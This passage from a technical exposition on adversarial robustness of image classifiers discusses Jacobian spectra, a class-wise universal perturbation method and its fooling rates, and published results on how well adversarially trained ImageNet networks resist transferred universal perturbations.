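where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. The penalty lowers the total on the right. The gap between the middle and the right depends on how much the Jacobians agree, and σ₁² equals the total only if they all amplify a single direction.

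Suppose two images have one-row Jacobians (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their squared lengths add up to 50, and σ₁² is 49 because the rows are nearly parallel. Halving both rows lowers σ₁² to 12.25, while making them perpendicular without changing their lengths lowers it to 25. Halving helps more here, but with n nearly parallel rows of equal length, making them perpendicular lowers σ₁² by a factor of about n.

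Smaller derivatives alone don't prove that a network is more robust, because dividing every class score by ten shrinks the Jacobian without moving any boundary. This rescaling doesn't change the ratio of σ₁² to the total on the right, so comparing the ratio before and after training would show whether the penalty also makes the Jacobians of different images agree less.

### The spectrum on an adversarially trained network

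The 2019 paper *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* measures the spectrum itself, on ordinary and adversarially trained networks for handwritten digits. Its main subject is a fast attack with a separate perturbation for each class. The attack copies the network's weights into a linear network, leaving out the activation functions and replacing max pooling with average pooling. The linear network multiplies the image by a matrix whose row u_i belongs to class i. For images of class j, the perturbation is

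ε · sign( average of the other rows − u_j ),

which lowers the score of class j relative to the average of the others as fast as the ∞-norm limit allows. Computing it takes one backward pass per class and no images. The attacker does need to know the class of each image, so this is a weaker kind of attack than a universal perturbation.

On five ImageNet networks, the perturbations had fooling rates between 34% and 52% with a limit of 10, compared with 8–10% for random vectors. On VGG-16, a per-image version that linearizes the network around each image had a fooling rate of 99.4%. Aiming at the average of the other classes instead of the nearest one lowered this to 96.2%. Leaving out the activation functions caused the largest drop, to 46.0%. The rate also varied between classes on VGG-16, with 77 of the 1,000 classes below 20% and 37 above 80%. The same classes tended to be vulnerable on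 ResNet-18.

To compute the singular values, the paper collects the FGSM perturbations of the test digits as the columns of a matrix. FGSM changes practically every pixel by the same amount, so the columns all have about the same length, which, as with unit normals, doesn't reflect the distance to the decision boundary. On the ordinary network, the singular values fell quickly, and random vectors from the span of the first five singular vectors, scaled to the ∞-norm limit, fooled the network on an average of 36% of other test digits. On the adversarially trained network, the singular values fell more slowly, and the same kind of vector fooled the network on only 1.7%.

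The drop from 36% to 1.7% would happen if the boundaries had moved away, even if the directions were as similar as before. Only the slower decay is evidence that the directions are less similar.

A slow decay of the singular values doesn't exclude a weak shared direction. In the invented example, c accounted for 1% of the squared length and still worked for every image. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that perturbations for adversarially trained networks have no shared direction, and so a single vector can't fool many images.

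FGSM uses the gradient at the image, which is parallel to the boundary normal only if the network is nearly linear between the image and the boundary. The paper's results suggest that this condition holds less well after adversarial training. For pairs of digits, the paper fitted a hyperplane to boundary points found by interpolating between images and their adversarial versions. On the ordinary network, the fit had an R² (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.9 for 38 of 81 pairs. On the adversarially trained network, no pair reached 0.9 and most were close to 0. The slower decay may therefore come partly from gradients that no longer point towards the boundary.

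By contrast, the street-scene ratios suggest that per-image training left the agreement between directions about the same. Both results may be right, because the tasks have little in common. Decomposing DeepFool perturbations of the same images on an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of one ImageNet network would be a better test than either.

### Robust networks for ImageNet

In 2023, Weng and colleagues attacked robust versions of ResNet-50 with universal perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50, under an ∞-norm limit of 10. Four of the robust networks came from per-image adversarial training with different limits. The ∞-norm limits used in that training, 0.5 and 1, are presumably out of 255, which would make them 10 to 20 times smaller than the limit on the universal perturbations. The table gives fooling rates for two of the six loss functions they tried, with perturbations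 trained on ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Loss that separates the class scores | Loss that raises activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 78.5% |
| Adversarially trained, 2-norm 0.1 | 24.9% | 22.8% |
| Adversarially trained, 2-norm 0.5 | 17.2% | 16.1% |
| Adversarially trained, ∞-norm 0.5 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| Adversarially trained, ∞-norm 1 | 12.8% | 10.5% |
| Trained on images with altered styles | 45.1% | 26.0% |
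| Trained on altered and ordinary images | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Trained on mixtures of distorted images (AugMix) | 63.5% | 41.2% |

The rates on the adversarially trained networks were between 9.8% and 25.9% for all six losses, with training images from either ImageNet or COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. The lowest of these rates are about the same as those for random noise on ordinary ResNets. Training on stylized or distorted images, without any attack, protected networks much less. With a generator network that adapts the perturbation to each image, the rates reached 48.0% on the network with the weakest adversarial training but stayed below 14% on the one trained with an ∞-norm of 1.

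However, these perturbations came from a different network, so the rates are low partly because they transfer poorly to this one. The same score-separating perturbation fooled four other ordinary networks on 71% of images on average, so transfer between ordinary networks is much better. In this respect, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 differs more from an ordinary ResNet-50 than an ordinary network of a different design does.

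An attacker who has the robust network would compute the perturbation on it directly and would probably do better. Shafahi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, and the PGD-trained network lost only about one point of accuracy. But that network had trained against perturbations of the same size as the attack, while the ImageNet networks had trained against much smaller ones, so the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of how the ImageNet networks would do.
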